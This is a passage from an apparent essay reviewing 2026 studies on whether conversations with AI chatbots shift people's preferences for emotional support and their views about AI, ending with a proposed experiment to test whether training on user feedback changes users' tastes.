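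In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured preferences directly. In two experiments, people recalled an emotional experience, said whether they would rather discuss it with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI again, whether or not they had initially wanted one. Random assignment avoids Chen and Risen's objection that a choice may only reveal what someone already liked. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

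As in the exotic recipe example, some of this shift may come from people correcting a mistaken belief. Before the conversations, they expected less emotional support from an AI than from a human, and a good conversation could correct that pessimism. Shi and colleagues are still concerned about the direction of the shift, because each conversation with an AI makes the next one more likely and people may turn to each other less. Their results show the effect of exposure, since nobody trained these systems on the participants' reactions during the experiments.

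People's general views about AI may be more stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour that they had written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that their description still represented their preferences. This probably overstates stability, because agreeing with your own old description is easier than writing a new one, and people in choice-blindness experiments often accept answers they never gave. Someone's general description might also stay the same while their choices between particular AI responses change.

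None of these experiments both trained a system on users' feedback and measured whether the users' preferences changed. Han and colleagues' experiment had already done the harder part by randomly assigning many people to systems trained with or without the hearts. To measure changes in preferences, a company could show people from each group the same pairs of finished answers a few weeks later, including some in a plain style that the bubbly version had stopped producing. If the groups chose differently, the training would have changed the users as well as the chatbot, and the company could then ask whether the users' tastes had changed or only their expectations.
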